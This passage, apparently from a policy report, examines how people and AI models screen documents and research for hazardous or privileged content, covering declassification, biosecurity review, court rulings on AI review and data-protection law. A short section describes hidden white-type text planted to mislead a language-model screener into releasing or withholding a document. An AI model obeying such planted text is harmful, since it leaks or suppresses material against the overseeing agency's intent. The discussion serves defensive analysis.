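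A small random sample could not have replaced the survey. If one page in 30,000 contains a secret, a random sample of 3,000 pages has a 90% chance of containing none. The department would have needed to sample about 90,000 pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one secret.

Page-by-page review also causes delay. In 1998 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) predicted that the new law would halt automatic declassification for at least several months. President Obama later told the National Declassification Center, which coordinates this work, to clear a backlog of nearly 400 million pages by the end of 2013. In 2012 FAS expected the Center to miss the deadline and mainly blamed the nuclear rule, which prevented agencies from declassifying files in bulk unless they could certify that the files were highly unlikely to contain nuclear information. At one minute a page, one person would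 need about 6.7 million hours, or roughly 4,000 years of work, to read the backlog once.

Trained reviewers can still withhold the wrong things. Burr found that Pentagon and Energy Department reviewers had blacked out how many missiles America had during the Cold War, although several defence secretaries had published the numbers in the 1960s and 1970s. The reviewers had also censored charts from a defence secretary's public 1971 report. The Pentagon restored those charts after an appeal. More checking by people with the same instructions would have repeated the mistake.

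### Expert review of biology papers

Unlike nuclear reviewers, who have an official guide to what is secret, biologists often have to judge whether a new result is dangerous before anyone has written a rule for it. In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, examined two papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The panel advised the journals to publish the main findings without the details that someone could misuse.

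The panel changed its mind a few months later. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised their papers. In late March the panel read the new versions in a closed session, questioned the scientists, and heard from public health officials, journal editors and security experts. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publication of Fouchier's after further changes. The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the advice, according to NIH (2012).

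NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. They expected the data to help scientists watch for dangerous strains, and they feared that censorship would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately. They also doubted that the health benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance was not good enough to use the data.

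The papers and the evidence had both changed by the time of the reversal, so it doesn't measure how consistent the experts were. The split vote is more informative, because all 18 voting members were judging the same revised paper. If an editor had asked only two of them, chosen at random, there would have been a 47% chance that they disagreed.

This kind of review also takes a lot of expert time. Eighteen voting members met for two days to consider two papers, which adds up to 36 person-days, not counting preparation or the earlier review. At that rate, 1,000 papers would take 18,000 person-days, or about 80 years of full-time work for one expert. The panel argued that scientists and funders should identify such risks early in a project instead of waiting until a paper is ready to publish.

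Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) dealt with some of the danger in a public test for AI systems by choosing safer material from the start. *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measure how much a model knows about subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of the most dangerous knowledge, so that a model's score would indicate the risk without the test providing instructions.

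At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. The researchers removed sensitive material and anything covered by US export controls. They also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to include, and left some out. These decisions about whole areas were important because a collection of thousands of questions near dangerous knowledge might be risky even if each question is harmless. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 a question.

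### Giving data only to approved researchers

The bird-flu panel saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with the people who needed them without publishing everything. *Science* adopted such a method in October 2025 for a paper by Microsoft researchers and partners, who had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' order-checking software did not reliably recognise them.

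The researchers worked confidentially with the companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the software, and announced the weakness only after the fixes were in wide use. They then asked government agencies and outside experts what to publish. Some favoured publishing everything so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others favoured withholding more.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. The paper is public, but the researchers sorted its data and code into tiers by potential hazard. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, institution and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with secrecy terms. The plan also allows the data to be opened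 when the risk subsides, and Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently.

Under this system, experts can spend their time judging a limited number of applicants. If they later discover that some of the data is more dangerous than they thought, they can stop distributing it and contact everyone who has it. They could also notice when one person requests pieces that would be hazardous together. None of this is possible once a file is on a public website.

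Experts must still screen the material before assigning it to a tier, and if they put a hazardous file in an open tier by mistake, they have leaked it. Approved users can also break their agreements or lose control of their copies. Honest researchers have to wait, explain their plans and sign secrecy terms, and a scientist without a well-known institution may find approval harder to get. That slows the independent checking that would reveal errors in the paper.

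### Language models as screeners for hazard

Language models could help with the first step by reading every submission and sending the worrying ones to experts. Journals are already interested in using them for other kinds of screening. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes uses such as checking whether a manuscript suits the journal, assessing its quality and detecting plagiarism. It also mentions a study in which models were up to 90% accurate at sorting abstracts for literature reviews.

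That figure doesn't show how well models would spot hazards, because when dangerous papers are rare, a model can miss them and still have high accuracy. It is hard to find published error rates for models that screen papers, datasets or AI developers' own reports for hazardous detail, and there may be none. It is also unclear how often experts check such screening where it happens.

A good test of a screening model would itself be dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of hazardous papers, researchers would need about 300 known examples, and the model would have to catch them all. That collection would be valuable to anyone planning an attack. Li and colleagues avoided building a dataset of truly sensitive information for the same reason. Publishing the model's mistakes would also show people how to get past it, a problem Microsoft's researchers faced with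 their own results. An agency could keep the test material secret and let approved outsiders run the test, but the public would have to trust the outsiders' summary.

The closest evidence comes from software that checks DNA orders. It examines genetic sequences rather than prose, but it too must find rare dangerous items among many harmless ones. A good record on ordinary orders would not have revealed its weakness against redesigned proteins. Even after a fix, it missed a small fraction of the redesigned versions, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall welcomed the work but asked which weaknesses remained undiscovered. He also noted that the researchers had not made the proteins in a laboratory, so they did not know whether the redesigned versions would be harmful.

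James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, is less worried. His company has referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, and he thinks very few people attempt misuse. He may be right, but the company can refer only the orders it notices, so the low count could also mean that the software misses some attempts.

### Releasing less, or later

When nobody can check well enough, an organisation can withhold a whole category of material. Suppose a million documents include ten hazardous ones, and nine of those are among the 10,000 documents from one weapons office. The organisation can prevent nine of the ten leaks by withholding that office's files, without reading anything. Finding the tenth would mean reading the other 990,000 documents, which would take 16,500 hours at one minute each. A reader who catches 80% of hazardous documents would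 still have a 20% chance of missing it.

The drawback is that almost 10,000 harmless documents stay closed. Experts could clear many of these for release by reading the office's files first, which would take only 167 hours. The Energy Department has similarly closed groups of files that seemed most at risk until its staff could analyse them. Because so few people are qualified, it makes sense to assign them to the files where hazardous material is most concentrated.

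This depends on knowing where the hazards are. If the tenth document is in a category everyone considers safe, the agency will release it. The nuclear law's exception for records "highly unlikely" to contain secrets carries the same risk.

Delay works best when someone can use the time to remove the danger. Microsoft's researchers could wait for companies to improve their software, which made the weakness much less useful to an attacker. But a working weapon design may remain dangerous for decades. The Energy Department warns that old designs may be especially useful to a state or group building its first bomb, because they are simpler.

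Recent proposals for biology are meant to keep restrictions narrow. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, proposes that governments and funders limit access to a small set of pathogen data that could make AI systems more dangerous, and leave almost all other data open. A January 2026 framework from the non-profit NTI would also restrict some AI tools, with tighter controls on riskier ones, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

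Even narrow restrictions can hold back research. Li and colleagues complained that AI developers often kept the details of their tests for dangerous abilities private, which made it harder for other scientists to measure the risks or find ways to reduce them. Restrictions can also outlast the danger. The proposal in *Science* would have governments regularly reassess their restrictions, so that data does not stay closed just because nobody has reviewed the decision.

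## What laws and court rulings require of human and machine review

The page-by-page requirement in the law on nuclear secrets is unusual because it fixes how much of a collection agencies must review. Most other rules describe the care an organisation must take but let it decide how many items people read.

### The 25-year rule

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs the declassification of most other US government secrets. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still described it as the order that guides agencies. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed".

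This order underlies the State Department's yearly cable reviews, but it does not require anyone to read any of the records. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* gives examples of what agency heads may protect for longer, such as the identity of a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Some of these exemptions can last up to 75 years. A regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, also requires an agency that finds another agency's secrets in its files to identify those records for referral, so that the other agency can decide whether to declassify them.

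The Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives, checks how well agencies do this. Its staff visit agencies with significant declassification programmes and grade a selection of their recent reviews. According to the National Archives, they look for three kinds of error:

- a "missed equity", where the reviewer did not notice another agency's secret, which could lead to a leak
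- an "improper exemption", where the reviewer tried to withhold a record for a reason that the agency's own guide does not allow
- an "improper referral", where the reviewer sent a record to an agency that had no proper claim to decide on it, which mainly causes delay.

An agency's wrongful release of one of its own secrets does not clearly fit any of these categories. But the categories apply equally well to decisions by people and by software, so the office could in principle grade the State Department's cable model as it grades a human team. The order sets no maximum error rate for either.

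Human reviewers have made serious errors. When the office sampled records that agencies had withdrawn from public shelves, it judged that 24% were clearly unsuitable for continued classification and another 12% were questionable.

Agencies also supply much of the evidence about their own performance. The Information Security Oversight Office's *FY2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* draws on their self-assessments and on targeted inspections. In an earlier report, the office recommended ending the current system of automatic declassification because the system could not keep up. The year before that, the office had warned that the system could not meet its requirements even for existing paper records.

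### Accidental disclosure in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, a party that accidentally hands over a privileged document may lose the right to keep it confidential, which lawyers call waiver. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) prevents waiver if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the party promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

The rule does not define "reasonable steps." In an explanatory note, its drafters suggested that judges might consider the number of documents and the time available. They added that a party that screened for privilege with advanced analytical software may have taken reasonable steps, so the rule has allowed for machine screening since it took effect in 2008.

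In *Datel Holdings v. Microsoft* (2011), the judge ruled that Microsoft kept its privilege over emails its reviewers had missed, because it had used a reasonable review procedure. A software fault had cut off part of some email chains, so reviewers could not see the text that showed the emails were privileged.

Felman Production lost its privilege in *Mt. Hawley Insurance v. Felman Production* (2010). It had handed over 377 privileged documents to its insurer, partly because a database fault kept its keyword search from finding some of them. The judge held that Felman should have sampled the documents to test whether the search had worked.

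Software failed in both cases, and the judge did not calculate an error rate in either. Felman disclosed far more documents than Microsoft, but it also had no test results to show the judge. Checking a sample might have revealed the fault before the documents went out, and would have been evidence of care even if Felman hadn't found the fault.

Parties can avoid disputes over whether they took reasonable steps. Rule 502(d) lets a judge order in advance that disclosure in the case will not waive privilege, however careless the party was. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes such an order in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. The order protects the party's legal position, but the opponent may still have read the document.

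Judges can also act when a party claims privilege too broadly. In July 2026, a judge in Washington state found "serious questions" in Amazon's privilege review in a monopoly case (Wilts, 2026, *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says*). The judge ordered Amazon to produce several documents and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ask for a second review.

### *Rio Tinto* and the warning against a higher standard

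Most court rulings on machine review concern an earlier step, in which each side looks for documents that the other has requested. Lawyers call these documents responsive. A document missed at this step is not handed over, so the rulings give much less guidance on leaks.

Courts use the term technology-assisted review (TAR) for software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and then ranks or classifies the rest. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved its use in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, apparently the first court decision to do so. By *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (Peck, 2015), he considered it settled law that a party may use TAR.

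Peck wrote that it is "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review". He reasoned that if opponents could demand more proof from parties that used software, the legal arguments might cost more than the software saved, and lawyers would go back to slower methods. He also cited a 2014 Tax Court decision, *Dynamo Holdings*, which compared the choice of software to the choice between a paralegal, a junior lawyer and a senior lawyer. Courts do not normally make that choice for a party. An opponent who can support a claim that the result is incomplete can ask the court to order more.

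Yet the plan that Peck approved in the same opinion required far more testing than manual reviewers usually face. Before handing over documents, each party had to read a random sample of those the software had rejected and disclose the implied recall. The sample had to be large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which meant 2,395 documents for a collection of a million. Parties that used search terms to narrow the collection had to sample the discarded documents too. The parties also had to show each other the non-privileged documents they had used to train the software, including the irrelevant ones.

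The plan set no minimum recall, and Peck stressed that the parties had agreed to these tests themselves. Judges had disagreed about whether a court should order parties to share their training documents, and Peck left the question open. Instead of sharing them, he suggested estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what the party had produced, and sampling the rejected documents.

### Generative AI as the reviewer

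Traditional TAR learns from lawyers' decisions, whereas a generative model can follow written instructions without training examples from the case. Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that, at the start of 2026, courts had not yet addressed whether such a model could make the final decision on a document or how to measure its errors.

*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, gave a partial answer. LinkedIn Premium subscribers had sued the company, claiming it had monopolised professional networking and overcharged them. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select 204,444 documents and planned to have Relativity aiR, a tool built on a large language model, decide which were responsive. People would check samples from each category of decision. Reading all the documents at one minute each would have taken about 3,400 hours, or two years of work for one person.

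The plaintiffs asked for error rates, an estimate of elusion and the number of human reviewers, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request. The parties' agreement required them to disclose that they were using TAR, and she held that LinkedIn had done this and more. The plaintiffs would have to point to a specific deficiency in the documents they had received to get the figures.

Peck, now retired from the bench, and a colleague called Beeler's order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role (DLA Piper, 2026). But nobody had asked her to rule on that. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the plaintiffs never objected to the model making the final decisions. The order also does not bind other courts and, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, does not describe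 how LinkedIn would screen the documents for privilege afterwards. It is therefore weak support for letting a model decide alone which privileged documents to withhold.

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reads the order as confirming that generative AI faces no separate or heightened standard. That fits what Beeler did, but the plaintiffs must find evidence of a gap without seeing the rejected documents, which would best reveal one. Only LinkedIn has those documents, so only it can measure the elusion rate.

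In December 2025, England's Competition Appeal Tribunal took a more cautious view in *Gormsen v. Meta*, declining to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal found the technology acceptable where it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

### Who has to measure recall

Two days after *Schulte*, another judge in the same California district, Thomas Hixson, ordered a test of human decisions in *FTC v. Uber*. Uber's lawyers had trained a TAR system by marking documents as responsive or not, and the system was rating only about 10% as responsive. The FTC suspected the lawyers had been too strict. Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training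 Documents Granted by Court* (2026).

A sample of 300 rejected documents can be quite informative. If the lawyers marked 10% of the training documents as responsive and the FTC finds no mistakes in the sample, then by the rule of three, the error rate among all the rejected documents is at most about 1%. The lawyers would then have found at least about 92% of the responsive documents in the training set, assuming those they accepted were truly responsive. But Hixson ordered the test because the lawyers' decisions had trained a machine. If the same lawyers had read every document themselves and made the same mistakes, the FTC would have had no training set to ask about.

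The FTC also wanted Uber to raise its recall target from 75% to 85%. Hixson refused because the deadline was only 11 days away. He did not rule that 75% was good enough.

Parties have often agreed to stricter tests than these judges ordered. Under the agreed order in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a party that uses AI must sample the rejected documents, with the same margin of error as in *Rio Tinto*. The expected elusion rate is no more than 3%. The party must also disclose its instructions to the model and report any change within three business days. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares the case with *Schulte* and attributes the difference to what the parties had negotiated.

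The 3% limit is easier to meet than it sounds. If 10% of a collection is responsive, software could miss more than a quarter of the responsive documents and still pass. If only 2% is responsive, even software that rejected every document would pass, so an agency that applied the same limit to sensitive content could approve a screener that caught nothing.

In July 2026 the parties to a lawsuit over health-insurance payments agreed on a better test, described in their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) to the court. An expert reads 400 documents that the review accepted, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,200 that the software excluded, without knowing which group each came from. The parties use the results to estimate recall for the software and human review combined, and aim for at least 70%.

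For example, the review might accept 50,000 documents, human reviewers might reject 100,000, and the software might exclude 850,000. Suppose the expert considers 380 documents in the first sample responsive, and 12 in each of the others. The estimates are then:

| Group | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50,000 | 380 of 400 | 47,500 |
| Rejected by people | 100,000 | 12 of 400 | 3,000 |
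| Excluded by software | 850,000 | 12 of 1,200 | 8,500 |

Estimated recall is 47,500 out of 59,000, or about 81%. Ignoring the reviewers' mistakes would raise the estimate to 85%. Given chance variation in the last sample alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 87%. The parties agreed that 70% recall would not settle the matter by itself, because missing one important document can be worse than missing many duplicates.

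A recall of 70% would be alarming in sensitivity screening. In the earlier example of a million documents, 20,000 of them sensitive, it would mean 6,000 leaks.

This agreement applies only to parties that choose TAR. A party that has lawyers read every document does not have to take the test, so its recall could be 60% without anyone finding out. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) observes that opponents often ask for error rates and elusion estimates when a party discloses that it will use generative AI. Parties that use human reviewers seldom have to measure those reviewers' recall.

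Some courts have imposed the same test on human and machine review. In a 2018 price-fixing case over chicken, the judge appointed Maura Grossman, co-author of the studies of manual review described earlier, as special master to manage disputes. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* explains that her validation plan applied to both TAR and "exhaustive manual review". An expert had to check 500 documents marked responsive, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that TAR had excluded from human review, again without knowing which was which. A federal court in Virginia adopted a similar rule for both methods in 2020.

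Judges can also order checks of purely human decisions. In June 2025, in lawsuits by passengers who accused Uber drivers of sexual assault, a California court let Uber audit samples of the social media posts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* notes that the court acknowledged departing from tradition, which leaves such decisions to the party that holds the documents.

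No federal rule of procedure requires either side to meet a recall target. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that a response is proper, but it has never required lawyers to read every document. If a model reads most of them, the lawyer's inquiry has to cover the instructions to the model, the sampling and the records of both.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

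Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

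The EU AI Act does not require a person to check a fixed share of decisions or spend a minimum time on each. Its closest rule covers identifying people remotely from their faces or other biological features, and usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. Developers must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no general minimum accuracy.

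The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Most release screening will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law, but under the Act's introductory text, this category is not meant to cover administrative tasks such as anonymising court decisions. The French court's tool for hiding names should not count as high-risk on that ground. The list does not mention freedom-of-information requests either. A redaction tool could still count as high-risk if it were part of a larger system with a listed use.

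### "Meaningful" human involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. European regulators have advised that organisations cannot avoid the restriction with a token human check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

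In 2023 the EU's highest court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's credit scores automatically. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agency whose reviewers nearly always accept a model's output might have trouble proving that people make the decisions.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more such decisions than the old law did, but people can still challenge a significant one and ask for human intervention. Neither the British nor the European rules set a review time or share of cases that would make human involvement meaningful.

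It is uncertain how far these rules apply to release screening. If software alone refuses a patient's request for her own medical records, she has a good argument that it has made a significant decision about her. Someone whose address appears in another person's file would find that harder to argue. A leak could seriously harm him, but the agency may say that it made a decision about a document, not about him.

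The general duty to keep personal data secure applies whether a person or a machine does the screening. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that contained a hidden sheet listing 9,483 officers and staff. The UK's data-protection regulator fined the force £750,000 and concluded that simple procedures could have prevented the leak. The duty sets no accuracy threshold for screening, but an organisation usually has to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it.

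### US guidance on high-impact AI

The main guidance for American agencies is M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or privacy. The definition also covers effects on information the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

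The memo requires agencies to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, agencies must also offer people affected by the system's decisions a way to appeal. The memo does not specify what share of decisions people must check or set a maximum error rate.

Homeland Security's planned redaction tool could fit this definition, although the department's inventory labels it "not high-impact." But the memo excludes national security systems, which may well include the State Department's cable model because it handles classified cables.

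Agencies that leak personal data can also be sued under the Privacy Act, as in the Epstein victims' lawsuit, but plaintiffs can recover damages under the Act only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

Executive Order 13526 sets the 25-year limit. The other numbers in this table come from agreements or orders in particular cases.

| Rule | What people must do | What machines must show | Numerical threshold |
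|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Identify exempt information before records reach the 25-year limit, and refer other agencies' secrets | Nothing separate | 25 years, but no error rate or share to review |
| Rule 502(b) | Take reasonable steps to prevent disclosure and to correct it | Nothing separate, though testing helps to prove reasonable steps | None |
| Rule 26(g) | Certify a response after a reasonable inquiry | Nothing separate | None |
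| *Rio Tinto*, agreed plan | Review samples of rejected documents | Implied recall | Margin of error of 2 points at 95% confidence; no minimum recall |
| *Schulte* | Check samples, as LinkedIn had promised | That the party disclosed its use, unless the opponent identifies a specific deficiency | None |
| *FTC v. Uber* | Hand over a sample of documents that reviewers rejected | Recall under Uber's own plan | 300 documents; 75% recall |
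| *Cerebras*, agreed order | Review a sample of documents the AI rejected | Elusion rate, instructions and methods | Elusion of no more than 3% |
| Health-insurance lawsuit, agreed plan | Test accepted, rejected and excluded documents blind, if the party uses TAR | Recall for the whole process | 2,000 documents; at least 70% recall |
| Chicken price-fixing order | Take the same blind test after manual review as after TAR | Results of the test | Up to 3,000 documents |
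| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee high-risk systems, with the power to overrule them | That people can understand, correct and stop the system | None for release screening, most of which is probably outside the article |
| GDPR and UK data-protection law | Take a meaningful part in significant decisions | Nothing separate on accuracy | None |
| M-25-21 | Oversee high-impact systems and handle appeals | Results of testing, an impact assessment and monitoring | None |

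## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

Courts and opponents often ask parties that review documents with software for error estimates, but seldom ask parties that rely on people. Surveys suggest that many people would also expect the software to make fewer errors than human reviewers.

### What people say they want

A radiology department in Copenhagen had just started using software to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays when it misclassified the first patient. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports the error rates that the department's staff said they would accept. On average, the 44 people in the final results would tolerate errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, the software had made errors in 13% of cases, which was about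 the same as human readers (10% to 14%) but almost twice the rate the staff would accept from AI.

This was an informal poll at one morning meeting. The researchers also excluded one person who would have tolerated an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 members of the public in Sweden, and 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied. One scenario described a nurse who correctly referred 84 of 100 patients whose chest pain was an emergency, and mistakenly referred 66 of 100 whose chest pain was not. The doctors wanted an AI to catch 95 of the emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups wanted no more than 50 mistaken referrals.

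The respondents knew the nurse's error rates, so they weren't assuming that people make no mistakes. But they could ask for fewer misses and fewer false alarms without having to choose between them. As Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease if it calls everyone sick.

In a collection with 20,000 sensitive documents, raising recall from 84% to 95% would cut leaks from 3,200 to 1,000. The public's standard of 100% would be almost impossible to verify, because reviewers would have to read nearly everything the machine cleared to rule out any leaks.

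People seem to care less about who makes a decision when they have to weigh that against other factors. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the decision was checked, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision or checked it. Accuracy also mattered most in a survey described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), although a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit.

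All these surveys are about medicine, and there may be none about releasing documents. The answers could well differ, because a missed disease and a false alarm can both harm the same patient, whereas a leak harms someone named in a file and over-withholding harms the person who asked to read it.

### Losing trust after one mistake

People may also judge the same mistake more harshly when a machine makes it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants predicted how well business students would do or how many airline passengers each US state would have. They then chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on a person, usually themselves.

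The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. In the first, betting on it would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results, including its errors, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four experiments that made this comparison, that was true even of those who had seen the model do better than the person. Seeing a person's larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in the person.

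This seems to conflict with the experiments on automation bias, in which reviewers accepted a machine's wrong answers. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each practice prediction. Document reviewers rarely learn that a cleared document was sensitive, so they may trust a poor model for months. The public may turn against a good model after a single leak makes the news.

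*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its predictions slightly. An agency could win over reluctant reviewers by letting them make small changes to the AI's decisions, but it would have to check that those changes didn't cause more leaks.

These findings show what people want, but if an agency goes back to less accurate human reviewers because the public forgives them more easily, more people will have their details exposed. The case for a stricter standard therefore needs some reason why a machine's mistakes are worse or harder to control.

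### One mistake repeated across a collection

A single model tends to make the same mistake wherever the same situation arises, whereas a hundred human readers have different habits and blind spots. Suppose a model does not recognise an old form on which police listed informants, and so clears all 1,000 of these forms in a collection of a million documents. A hundred readers would probably catch many of them. The model's leaks would also all harm the same group of people, and anyone who found one form would know how to search for the rest.

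Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that only machines make decisions with wide reach. A supreme court's ruling can bind a whole country, and they argue that high stakes call for a high standard whether a person or a machine decides. A mistaken instruction can give human screeners' errors the same wide reach. The State Department's cable reviewers misread the declassification guidance as a group, and every reviewer who followed the Epstein protocol had to treat victims' school records as irrelevant.

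A repeated mistake can also be easier to repair. If the machine cleared 952,500 documents, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three of the police forms. The agency could then search for the others and withhold them all. If tired readers had made 1,000 unrelated slips, finding three in the sample would not help the agency much in locating the other 997.

That advantage disappears if nobody takes a sample, or if the mistake is too rare to show up in one. With only 50 copies of the form, the sample would have about a 15% chance of containing any of them. Repeated mistakes are therefore a strong reason to sample a machine's decisions before release, and to sample unusual types of document separately. They justify a stricter limit on errors only when the leaks do more harm together than they would separately, as they might if the forms exposed a network of informants.

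### Unfamiliar material

A model can do much worse on material unlike its training data, as the older classifiers did when researchers tested them on another White House official's files. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill thinks this kind of difference justifies treating machines more strictly. He argues that we cannot see how people reach their decisions either, but that human thinking is "stable and uniform" by comparison. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and have different goals, so their failures are harder to foresee. Hill begins with fears that an AI could destroy humanity, but he applies the same argument to ordinary harms, such as new forms of racial discrimination hidden in the system's workings.

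People also fail on unfamiliar material, as the unaided reviewers in the Glasgow experiment did. People's predictable failures, such as missing rare items, can be serious too.

A person may notice that something is unfamiliar. A reviewer who moves from trade files to police files may not know that a codename refers to an informant, but she can see that she doesn't understand the word and ask a colleague. A model might give the same page a sensitivity score of 0.02, as low as the score it gives a harmless page, and then nothing would prompt anyone to check it.

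The agency can measure how much the unfamiliar topic matters by testing the model and the reviewer on the same few hundred police files and comparing their answers with labels from an expert in police work. If the model catches 95% of the sensitive files and the reviewer catches 80%, the unfamiliar topic is no longer a good reason to prefer the reviewer. Hill accepts that the difference between people and AI might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and had been observed for a long time. An agency that replaces its model every few months can't observe any version for long, so it needs to repeat the test with each new one.

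### Text written to mislead the machine

A language model can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. A contractor who wanted to keep a bad inspection report secret could add a line in white type claiming that the report identifies an informant. A scientist who wanted to publish a dangerous protocol could add a line claiming that a biosecurity panel had approved it.

People believe false labels too. Specialists at Sandia were more likely to miss classified content when the screen wrongly labeled it "unclassified". The threat of text written to fool a language model also depends on the collection. Cables from 1997 were not written for that purpose, but the threat is more serious for recent emails from outsiders or papers whose authors want them published.

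A line in white type can mislead a model but not a person reading the page on screen, and a trick that works on one document may work on thousands. Random sampling is a poor defence against a writer trying to get a particular document past the machine, because the sample will almost certainly miss it. Before an agency screens recent material, it should have people try to fool its model and should strip out hidden text, but it can take far fewer precautions with a box of old letters.

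A stricter limit on the average error rate would not help much, because a model that leaks only ten documents in a million is still dangerous if an outsider can choose which ten.

### Nobody to discipline or sue

An agency can retrain, demote or dismiss a careless reviewer, but none of these penalties would deter a model. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need penalties because they have motives to behave badly, which machines lack. That reply works for an official who leaks a file for money. But many leaks come from haste or inattention, and the threat of penalties may also make a reviewer more careful.

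Fear of blame may also make a reviewer too cautious. Leaking a name can end a reviewer's career, while few reviewers get into trouble for redacting too much, so they have good reason to withhold anything doubtful.

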